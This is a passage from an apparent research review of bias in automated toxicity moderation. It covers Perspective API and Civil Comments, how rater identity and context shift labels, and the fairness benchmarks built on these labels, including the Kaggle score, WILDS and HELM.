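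The two versions differed much less when the team included comments of all lengths. The added examples were mostly short, so the remedy may not have helped with longer comments. Longer comments also had less bias to remove. The templates were short, simple sentences much like the ones the remedy targeted, so the large gains on them overstate the improvement on real comments. Both versions showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates.

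All these metrics depend on reliable labels, as Borkan and colleagues stress. Rater errors can make a biased classifier look better. In the earlier example, suppose the raters wrongly mark the harmless comment that scored 0.7 as toxic. It drops out of the harmless set, which leaves six pairs, five of them in the right order. BPSN AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.83 although the classifier hasn't changed. Templates avoid this problem because their writers decide the labels when they write the sentences, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

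### Names and ordinary news words

Names, like identity words, can shift a toxicity score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. The paper doesn't name its toxicity model, but Hede and colleagues identify it as Perspective. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment with different names were 0.10 to 0.12 apart.

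Most of this cancels out over many comments, but not all of it. On Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. These shifts are similar in size to the gap between PBS and MSNBC in Hede and colleagues' study, described earlier, which was only 0.02. Swapping names could also change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic, depending on the score threshold for that label.

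Prabhakaran and colleagues note that changing the name in a sentence can legitimately change its meaning. For example, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score. A score shift in one sentence therefore proves little, but the average shift over thousands of varied comments is better evidence that the model associates the name itself with toxicity.

Hede and colleagues tested 2,671 words from news transcripts, not just identity words, in five neutral sentences. The words that raised the toxicity score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or more included "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "Islam", "LGBT" and "feminism", even though Jigsaw had already altered Perspective to correct inflated scores for identity words. The choice of sentences may partly explain this, since a reader might suspect that a word somebody whispered or erased was an insult. But only 54% of the words that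 the team judged offensive reached 0.5 in any of the sentences, so "gay" had a higher maximum score than many actual insults.

Another 325 inoffensive words never reached 0.5 but had unusually high average scores. They included "Black", "White", "Christian", "Republican", "woman", "man", "she", "you", "Obama" and "Trump". A moderator using a threshold of 0.7 would never notice them, but their effects add up when averages are compared. The PBS transcripts had 1,708 segments with at least one of these words, and the MSNBC transcripts had 723.

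### What later audits found

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive audit of commercial services in *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and four competitors. One test used 50,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic, on which all the raters had agreed. They also read a sample of false positives from two other datasets and counted the neutral sentences that a service had flagged because of an identity word.

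| Service | False-positive rate on Civil Comments | Toxic comments missed | Neutral identity sentences among the sampled false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 20% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 15% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 27% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 18% |

Perspective had the fewest false positives on Civil Comments and the smallest share of the neutral identity errors, which suggests that Jigsaw's work on the problem had some effect. HateCheck, an earlier set of tests that the team cites, also found that Perspective sometimes flagged harmless text about particular groups but had no systematic bias against any of them.

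The results call for caution because Jigsaw published Civil Comments, and leaving out comments on which raters disagreed removed the hard cases. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on this dataset but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the three others, which are labelled for hate speech or offensiveness and contain more indirect hostility or shorter posts. Even on Civil Comments, its performance varied by group, with a pinned AUC of 0.86 for comments about LGBTQIA+ people, 0.87 for those about Black people and 0.98 for those about Latinx people. Five years earlier, Borkan and colleagues had also found that Black and gay people were among the groups most affected by bias.

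In a swap test, the team replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in Jigsaw's old templates and in sentences from HateXplain, a dataset of short social media posts. LGBTQIA+ words raised the scores of every service. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, while words for Latinx people often lowered them. A study that compared mean scores could therefore find a large gap between gay and straight people even if the sentences about them differed by only one word.

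"Gay" was also the word that contributed most to Perspective's false positives on HateXplain. In that dataset, 85% of the sentences with one of the tested minority words were labeled hate speech. A classifier trained on it would learn from data with the same imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia.

Many of the remaining errors are harder to fix by adding neutral sentences. Harmless uses of slurs made up 23% of Perspective's sampled false positives, and replies that argue against hate speech made up another 9%. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation fails to capture how differently members of a community feel about reclaimed slurs. The auditors also judged that 13% of the sampled false positives were hateful, meaning the classifier was right and the gold label was wrong.

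Other systems make different mistakes. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, a 2025 audit of the streaming site Twitch, found that Twitch's AutoMod filter had few false positives overall. In the dataset where most of them occurred, nearly 73% of the false positives contained profanity, and the researchers suspect that AutoMod relies too much on swear words. A bias study that used such a filter could mistake a group's casual swearing for hostility.

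Language models used as moderators depend less on single words, but they still misjudge harmless comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." The team then asked three models from 2023 and 2024 to imagine who had written each wrongly flagged comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes leaned towards politics and were more often about women than men. Such scenes don't reveal how a model reached its decision, so the researchers also added topic cues to the start of comments, which measurably changed the false-positive rate. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors than the smaller models, but its errors were more concentrated in particular topics, so a lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee a fairer comparison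 between groups.

Bias against a language can arise without any identity words. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023; it appeared at a conference in 2025) used Perspective to score 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation, while Italian tweets scored about the same as their translations. A moderator using a threshold of 0.7 would remove about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English.

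Machine translation might have softened the German insults, so the team also translated Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German. No words or characters explained the difference, but a few exact scores recurred often and made up more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault inside the model. Adding harmless examples for a list of words would not obviously correct it. If a researcher had used these scores to compare Germans with Italians, the results would mostly have reflected this fault.

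Hartmann and colleagues point out in the 2026 review that outsiders can measure such disparities in Perspective but can't explain them, because Jigsaw has not documented its training data and raters well enough. An open classifier is easier to inspect but can still be biased. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, and its documentation includes a warning about bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

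## Who rates the comments, and how the labels change with the rater

Jigsaw published almost nothing about the people who labelled Civil Comments. So in 2022, Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw chose new raters based on their identity and had them relabel part of the corpus.

### The same comments, three pools of raters

An outside company recruited raters in the United States aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. The team drew 25,500 comments from the corpus: 8,500 that mentioned African Americans, 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which gave 382,500 ratings.

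Raters scored each comment −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) or 1 (not toxic). The African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of the comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on 12.5%. About half the differences were toward more toxic ratings and half toward less toxic ones.

Some of these gaps must be chance, because each panel has only five people. If half the people in every group would call a comment toxic, two panels of five would still differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. Most comments are less evenly split, so chance would produce fewer large gaps over the whole sample. Finding out how many fewer would require comparing two panels from the same pool.

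Identities came up in 71% of the comments with a gap of at least one point, and in about 49% of those with no gap. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using specialised pools on comments that mention identities. But they had chosen two thirds of the sample because it mentioned one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly above the average for the whole sample.

To test for an overall difference, the team fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a model for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between the steps:

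log( P(rating ≤ j) / P(rating > j) ) = α_j + β_pool

Here j is a step on the scale, α_j reflects how common ratings at or below that step are, and β_pool shifts all of one pool's ratings up or down. Lower ratings mean greater toxicity, so a pool with a larger β finds more toxicity. Raising e to the difference between two pools' β gives an odds ratio. The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

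| Label | Control vs LGBTQ pool | Control vs African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

These differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 19.3% toxic. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but threats are rare, so a ratio of 0.714 would only lower a rate of 2% to 1.4%.

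The confidence intervals, such as 0.939 to 0.976 for toxicity in the LGBTQ comparison, are probably too narrow, so even the significant results may be less certain than they look. Apart from the α terms, the model had only three parameters, so it can't have estimated how strict each rater was. A few strict people who rated many comments could therefore make a whole pool look strict.

The average difference can also be small because large differences on individual comments cancel out. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour, and all five LGBTQ raters but no control raters called it toxic. Both comments are among the 100 with the largest gaps, some of which are probably due to chance, but their content makes a real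 difference of view plausible.

Where ratings differed by at least a point, the control raters labeled more comments toxic than either of the other pools did, so they didn't simply overlook hostility. In the comparison with the African American pool, the control raters found 7.2% of these comments toxic and the African American pool found 4.5%. In the comparison with the LGBTQ pool, the figures were 6.6% for the control raters and 5.3% for the LGBTQ pool.

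### Classifiers trained on each pool's labels

The team then trained three copies of BERT, an older Google language model, each on a different pool's ratings. They tested the models on template sentences, HateCheck and ordinary Civil Comments. The figures are AUCs, so higher is better.

| Model | Templates | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the control pool's labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
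| Trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on the African American pool's labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective, for comparison | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was the best of the three on templates and HateCheck, where it also beat Perspective, but the worst on Civil Comments. Its low score on Civil Comments is hard to read as a failure, because that test treated the labels from Jigsaw's original raters as correct. A model that perfectly reproduced the LGBTQ raters' judgements would be marked wrong wherever the two groups disagreed.

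Goyal and colleagues also calculated the BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless comments about a group outscore toxic comments about other things. The control model scored poorly for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". Training on the LGBTQ pool's labels raised the scores for all four, though only slightly for "gay". Training on the African American pool's labels raised the score for "muslim" but lowered it for "gay" and "queer", so labels from one minority did not always make the classifier fairer to another. Each pool had only one model, so some of the smaller differences could come from randomness in training.

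Changing the raters could change whether a classifier flagged a comment. One commenter supported LGBT people and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control model scored the comment 0.52 and the LGBTQ model scored it 0.12, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the control model would have flagged it.

### African American English

Goyal's team chose comments by the groups they mention, while Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied how people write, including in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%, though AAE speakers don't hear the second sentence as toxic.

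The team used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each tweet in two labelled collections was to be in AAE. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in a collection of 25,000 tweets, and with "abusive" at 0.35 in one of 100,000. The creators of the smaller collection had searched for terms from a list of hate speech, which would bring in AAE tweets with reclaimed slurs more often than ordinary AAE tweets. This could explain part of the first correlation.

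Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged AAE tweets far more often than tweets in white-aligned English. The first flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. For the second, which flagged tweets as abusive, the rates were 26% and 4.5%. These rates exclude any friendly AAE tweets that the raters had marked as offensive.

On a separate collection of tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive. Among tweets by people who had stated their race, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive". The team's reading of this as bias assumes that tweets in both dialects are equally toxic on average, which they did not test. But in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found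 the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. An October 2026 review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, still relies on both studies as evidence that automated moderation penalises the dialect.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about the writer would change the labels. Three groups of crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets, with five people from each group rating each tweet. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race.

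| Answers of "yes" about AAE tweets | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The text was the same each time, so some offensiveness labels depended on what raters knew about the writer. The experiment doesn't show which labels are right. Three quarters of the raters were white, and the team notes that some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. In that case, the extra information could also have led them to excuse tweets that were offensive.

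### What raters believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found little support for the idea that hiring more Black raters would help if white raters misread AAE. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

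Ratings of anti-Black posts varied much more with the raters' beliefs than with their race. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Conservatives also rated them less offensive than liberals did (−0.37). The average offensiveness score was 3.85 out of 5 from Black raters and 3.59 from white raters.

The study offers much weaker evidence for another finding it is often cited for, that raters with racist beliefs judge AAE more harshly. In the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist, and no detectable relation to rating them as offensive. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives found AAE posts more offensive, but the link with racist beliefs fell just short of significance.

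The team also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in the second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. This difference also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and the team calls the comparison a pilot.

### How often raters disagree

In the largest survey on this question, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-step scale, and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of the comments. When all five found some toxicity in a comment, they chose the same categories, such as insult or threat, in only 0.4% of cases.

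The researchers deliberately included many comments with Perspective scores in the range where people disagree most, so the 15% doesn't apply to ordinary text. In a pilot, agreement was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1 and about 65% for those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6.

Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

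| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

The toxicity ratio in Goyal's study, inverted to compare LGBTQ raters with the control pool, is only 1.04, far below the 1.64 here. The way Goyal's raters were recruited may explain much of the difference. They were all under 36 and had to score at least 75% on a screening test that explained the right answer after each mistake, and the company kept the most accurate. A test like that trains people to rate alike and removes many who don't. Ordinary labelling projects often use such tests, so their raters may differ from one another less than members of the public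 do.

A high odds ratio can also reflect how people use the scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), a reanalysis of the survey, compares each group's ratings with the crowd's view of how severe each comment was. The match between higher scores and greater severity was weakest for raters for whom religion is important, similarly weak for LGBTQ raters, and strongest for raters aged 18 to 24. A weak match could mean careless rating or a consistent but different view of what is severe, and a comparison with the crowd can't distinguish them.

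### Ratings with the earlier comment in view

Raters' answers also depend on whether they see the conversation around a comment. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed new raters 10,000 Civil Comments, each with the comment it replied to. For example, "Keep the hell out" looks hostile on its own, but not as a reply to a question about a film title containing "hell out".

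The share of raters who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of the comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers converted these shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same. The roughly 530 labels that changed still suggest that context matters, because toxic comments are rare and a random sample of 10,000 should contain only about 800.

Context may not have caused all of these changes, because the raters changed too. The original labels came from Jigsaw's panels, and the new ones from five high-accuracy raters per comment. Most Civil Comments had four original raters, so their share of toxic votes could stay the same under a five-rater panel only if it was 0% or 100%. Having a new panel relabel the same comments without seeing the context would have separated the two causes.

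The direction of the effect also varies. *Toxicity Detection* (2020), an earlier study of Wikipedia comments by some of the same researchers, found that people judged fewer comments toxic when they saw the context. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) found that people judged more Reddit comments toxic when they saw the title and image of the post under discussion. A title and an image can reveal whom a remark is aimed at, while a preceding comment may show that the writer was provoked or joking.

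### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose that 10% of raters belong to the group a comment discusses and that a platform assigns four raters at random. The chance that none of the four belongs to the group is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The chance that exactly one does is 29%, and the chance that two or more do is only 5%. A toxic gold label requires at least two votes, so if every member of the group finds a comment toxic and nobody else does, the comment will be labeled toxic about 5% of the time. In the reverse case, where everyone except the members finds the comment toxic, it will be labeled toxic 99.6% of the time.

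Real groups are less uniform. If members make up 10% of raters, and 80% of members and 20% of other people would call a comment toxic, a random rater has a 26% chance of calling it toxic (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2).

| Panel of four | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|
| Members of the group only | 97% |
| Raters drawn at random | 28% |
| Non-members only | 18% |

Adding more random raters would make the label more reliable but no closer to the members' view. With hundreds of raters, the toxic share would settle near 26%, and the comment would almost always count as non-toxic. Publishing the share instead of a yes-or-no label keeps the minority's votes, but the 26% doesn't show whether the objections come from one group or from scattered individuals.

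### Error or difference of view

For decades, researchers have mostly treated disagreement among raters as error. Methods dating back to 1979 estimate how reliable each rater is and combine the votes to recover one true label. This makes sense when people misread a question or stop paying attention, but less sense when a comment offends only gay readers, since neither group has made a mistake.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes that researchers handle disagreement between raters according to the task. They should fix disagreement that comes from slips or unclear instructions, but record and analyse it when the task requires raters to draw on their beliefs and experiences. Civil Comments probably has both kinds of disagreement, because its raters answered a personal question under instructions that may have conflicted.

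*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that comes from the text, from the task and from the rater. It also separates systematic variation from random variation. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that filters out unreliable ratings while keeping consistent differences between groups. Researchers need to know each rater's group to use this model, and Jigsaw did not release that information for Civil Comments.

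Recent work disagrees about how large group differences are, which partly determines whether they are worth keeping. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings in five tasks, including offensiveness. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, but adding the rater's ID number improved them much more, because the model could learn that person's habits. For raters the model had not seen in training, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The small gain from demographics had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, whose description worked like an ID number.

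Kumar and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2021. Choosing a separate Perspective threshold for each person raised accuracy by 86% on average, while choosing one for each demographic group raised it by 22%.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets, including Kumar's, with a model that accounts for each rater's strictness and each comment's overall offensiveness. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of traits did. For example, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In another dataset there were signs that women rated comments with slurs about prostitution more severely.

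In Kumar's data, the only traits with a clear effect in all three subsets the team analysed were whether the rater was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. These questions nearly repeat the toxicity question, so the answers explain little. The absence of demographic effects is also limited evidence, because the statistical method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero and the team analysed only about 16% of Kumar's data.

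*ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that toxicity ratings differ significantly between people who belong to the group a text targets and people who don't. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asians. The paper suggests that this is because Americans have become especially alert to harm against the first three groups and overestimate it.

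*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. But language models given the raters' demographics predicted average ratings better, even where they predicted individual ratings no better.

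Averaging many ratings exposes a group's shared tendency because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose 30% of one group and 33% of another would call a typical comment toxic. A single yes-or-no vote has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points, so the three-point difference can't be detected from one person's answer. The average of 10,000 independent votes has a standard deviation of only about half a point, which makes the difference easy to detect.

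Claims about bias usually rest on averages of this kind, so a small effect of rater identity can matter even though we can learn almost nothing from it about any one person. Suppose that members of each group would find 10% of the comments about their own group toxic, whether the group is Black people or Asian people. If outsiders with the tendencies found in *ModelCitizens* rated the comments instead, they might label 12% of those about Black people and 8% of those about Asian people toxic. A classifier that reproduced these labels exactly would have no false positives for either group, but its flag rates would differ by four percentage points entirely because of the choice of raters.

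## Civil Comments as the answer key in fairness benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test set with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare classifiers. Several fairness benchmarks use labels from Civil Comments as the correct answers. A classifier gets credit for matching a comment's label, regardless of who rated the comment or how evenly the raters split.

### The 2019 Kaggle score

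Jigsaw's 2019 Kaggle competition drew more than 3,000 teams, according to the company's slides on the website of Data Council, a conference organiser. The winners used BERT models. Contestants had to do well on comments in general and on comments about nine identities: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness.

The final score had four parts, each worth a quarter. One was the AUC on all comments. The others were averages of the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs over the nine identities. MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of machine-learning tasks for AI agents, reuses the contest, and its grading code contains the formula for these averages:

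M = ( (1/9) · Σ s_i^(−5) )^(−1/5)

Here s_i is the AUC for identity i, and the negative exponent gives low values more weight. If eight identities had an AUC of 0.95 and one had 0.80, M would be 0.924, compared with an ordinary average of 0.933. A small improvement for the weakest identity would raise M 2.8 times as much as the same improvement for one of the others. But M is still much closer to the average than to the lowest AUC. Raising the weakest identity from 0.80 to 0.95 would add less than 0.007 to the final score, so a contestant could rank well while doing badly on one group.

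MLE-bench's grader also rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs. With a threshold of 0.5, each AUC becomes the average of the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of non-toxic comments left unflagged. An AI agent's score therefore isn't comparable with a 2019 contestant's.

Duchêne and colleagues applied the same three averages to 16 models. Their best model had an overall AUC of 0.98 and averaged 0.96 on BNSP, but only 0.90 on BPSN and 0.88 on subgroup AUC. On BPSN and subgroup AUC, the models scored lower for comments about Black, homosexual, Muslim and white people than for comments about other groups.

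### Worst-group accuracy in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes Civil Comments among ten tests of how well models perform on data that differ from their training data. It uses the 448,000 comments with identity labels and splits them by news article, so that comments on one article never appear in both the training and test sets. It also merges some identities to make groups large enough to measure. "LGBTQ" combines five of the original labels, and "other religions" includes Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists.

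Eight identities, each divided into toxic and non-toxic comments, make 16 groups. A classifier's score is its accuracy in whichever group it handles worst:

Worst-group accuracy = the smallest of TPR_g and 1 − FPR_g over all eight identities g

Koh and colleagues replaced the Kaggle score with this measure after talking to the score's designers. They wanted something simpler, and subgroup AUC can be high even when a group would need its own threshold.

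They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in the ordinary way, by minimising average error. It got 92.2% of all test comments right but only 56.0% in its worst group. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) reports that 14.9% of the comments in which any rater saw an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the other comments that raters had checked. Overall, about 11% were toxic, so a model that called every comment non-toxic would score about 89% on average, only about three points below DistilBERT, and 0% in its worst group.

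Much of the 36-point gap came from the rarity of toxic comments, so it is weaker evidence of identity bias than it appears. Ordinary training skewed the model toward the non-toxic label, and it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments about other religions, for example. When Koh and colleagues trained the model on toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also attributes the imbalance across the 16 groups largely to the scarcity of toxic examples.

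Group-aware training added little to this. The method used, group DRO, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. With four groups, defined by the toxicity label and whether a comment mentioned Black people, it reached 70.0%, 0.8 points above the balanced model. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was 0.9 points for the balanced model and 2.0 for the group-aware one. A version with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did about as well.

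Koh and colleagues published results by group for a closely related model, which balanced its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments and also ignored identity:

| Comments that mention | Non-toxic comments classified correctly | Toxic comments classified correctly | Toxic share of the group's test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian people | 92.6% | 69.2% | 9.4% |
| Women | 90.0% | 73.7% | 13.8% |
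| Men | 88.4% | 75.1% | 15.4% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% | 14.9% |
| Muslim people | 80.7% | 72.1% | 23.3% |
| LGBTQ people | 76.0% | 73.7% | 27.5% |
| White people | 73.4% | 78.8% | 28.2% |
| Black people | 72.2% | 79.6% | 31.5% |

The model wrongly flagged 27.8% of the non-toxic comments about Black people and 7.4% of those about Christians. A researcher who used it to compare all the test comments about these two groups would find 44% and 13% flagged as toxic. According to the gold labels, 31.5% and 9.4% are toxic, so the model would widen the gap from 22 points to 31. Yet its worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher than the ordinary model's.

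Reichert and colleagues' results show a similar side effect. Their logistic regression model at first wrongly flagged 3% of non-toxic comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of those that didn't. After they balanced the training data by both toxicity and identity, the rates were 10% and 6%. The ratio between the two rates shrank, but the difference between them, which would distort a comparison of flag rates, doubled from 2 to 4 percentage points.

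### Language models on the same task

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) gave language models comments from the WILDS version and asked, "Is the passage above toxic?" The researchers chose this dataset because its identity labels let them compare accuracy across groups. Most models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored 66.8%. An Anthropic model scored 62.8% on comments about Christians and 54.7% on comments about Muslims.

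HELM also tested whether models still answered correctly after small changes to a comment that should not have mattered, scoring each model on its worst answer across the altered versions. On comments about Black people, the accuracy of Meta's OPT fell from 51.3% to 8.8%, while on comments about white people it fell from 50.8% to 24.3%. A model that guessed independently on each of four versions would get all four right only 6% of the time, so a very low score may mostly reflect guessing, but that doesn't explain why OPT did worse on comments about Black people.

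Newer language models do better, but they still often disagree with the gold labels. In October 2026, Yue and Vance reported that Haiku, a small Anthropic model, flagged 65.1% of the toxic comments in their sample and 18.8% of the non-toxic ones. On a set that was half toxic, it would match the gold labels on about 73% of comments. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, would get 76.5% by the same calculation. Haiku agrees with the gold labels nearly as well as one of the raters who produced them, but it makes far more false positives.

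### Scores that share a name

Recent papers use the WILDS version mostly to study spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. *UNMASK* (2026) identified ten, seven of which involved identities or related topics, such as racial terms or words for sexual orientation. BERT and its later variant RoBERTa relied on all ten. Intervening on the seven identity patterns shifted the models' predictions by about 43 to 52 percentage points.

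In November 2026, *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) called worst-group accuracy a critical metric for fairness-aware applications. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), from the same month, reports a worst-group accuracy of 44.0%, meaning that its classifier wrongly flagged 56% of non-toxic comments about Black people. The experiment took about a minute on a desktop computer, so the result shows that the problem persists in simple models but is only weak evidence about the best ones available.

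Worst-group accuracy is hard to compare across papers because they define the groups differently. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses the official 16 groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses four, based on the label and whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Combining the identities in this way can hide poor results on comments about Muslims behind better results on comments about women. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added groups for pairs of identities, such as non-toxic comments that mention both women and Black people, which brought the total to 72. With these groups, worst-group accuracy fell for every method, including group-aware training.

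Jigsaw's *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports a worst accuracy of 81.8% for a new model and lists it beside the 56.0% and 70.0% from WILDS, but these figures may not be comparable. WILDS measures accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity. The paper describes its own figure as the worst of eight identities and doesn't mention a split by label. About 68% of the WILDS test comments that mention Black people are non-toxic. If a model got 90% of these right and 56% of the toxic ones, its accuracy for the whole group would be 79%, but its worst-group accuracy under WILDS would be at most 56%. If Jigsaw did pool the labels, part of its apparent lead comes from the easier measure.

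### What a high score establishes

A classifier with high worst-group accuracy agrees with the raters fairly often on both the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each group. The metric doesn't measure how the classifier treats comments written by members of those groups. Koh and colleagues draw this distinction, but later papers have missed it. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the identity labels as the gender, race and religion of the people who wrote the comments. HELM links its results to the censorship of marginalised people's voices, although the data don't identify who wrote the comments.

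Toxicity scores can differ widely between groups of writers even when the text doesn't mention any group. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran a public toxicity classifier on samples of African American English and Standard American English, and the mean scores were 0.28 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Without human labels for these texts, the gap could reflect bias or a real difference in toxicity. A benchmark that groups comments by whom they mention would not reveal the gap.

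The benchmark also can't detect a bias that the classifier shares with the labels, since a classifier gets credit for repeating the raters' mistakes. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that equal results on imperfect labels imply equal results on correct ones if the labels are wrong equally often for every group and the classifier's output depends on the correct label only through the imperfect one. If label error rates differ between groups, equal scores can give what the paper calls a "false impression of fairness".

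For example, imagine that a classifier flags 80% of the comments labelled toxic and 10% of those labelled non-toxic, for two groups alike. The raters missed 10% of the toxic comments about group a and 30% of those about group b. The classifier flags the missed comments at the same 10% rate as the others labelled non-toxic. Its real true-positive rates are then

Group a: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

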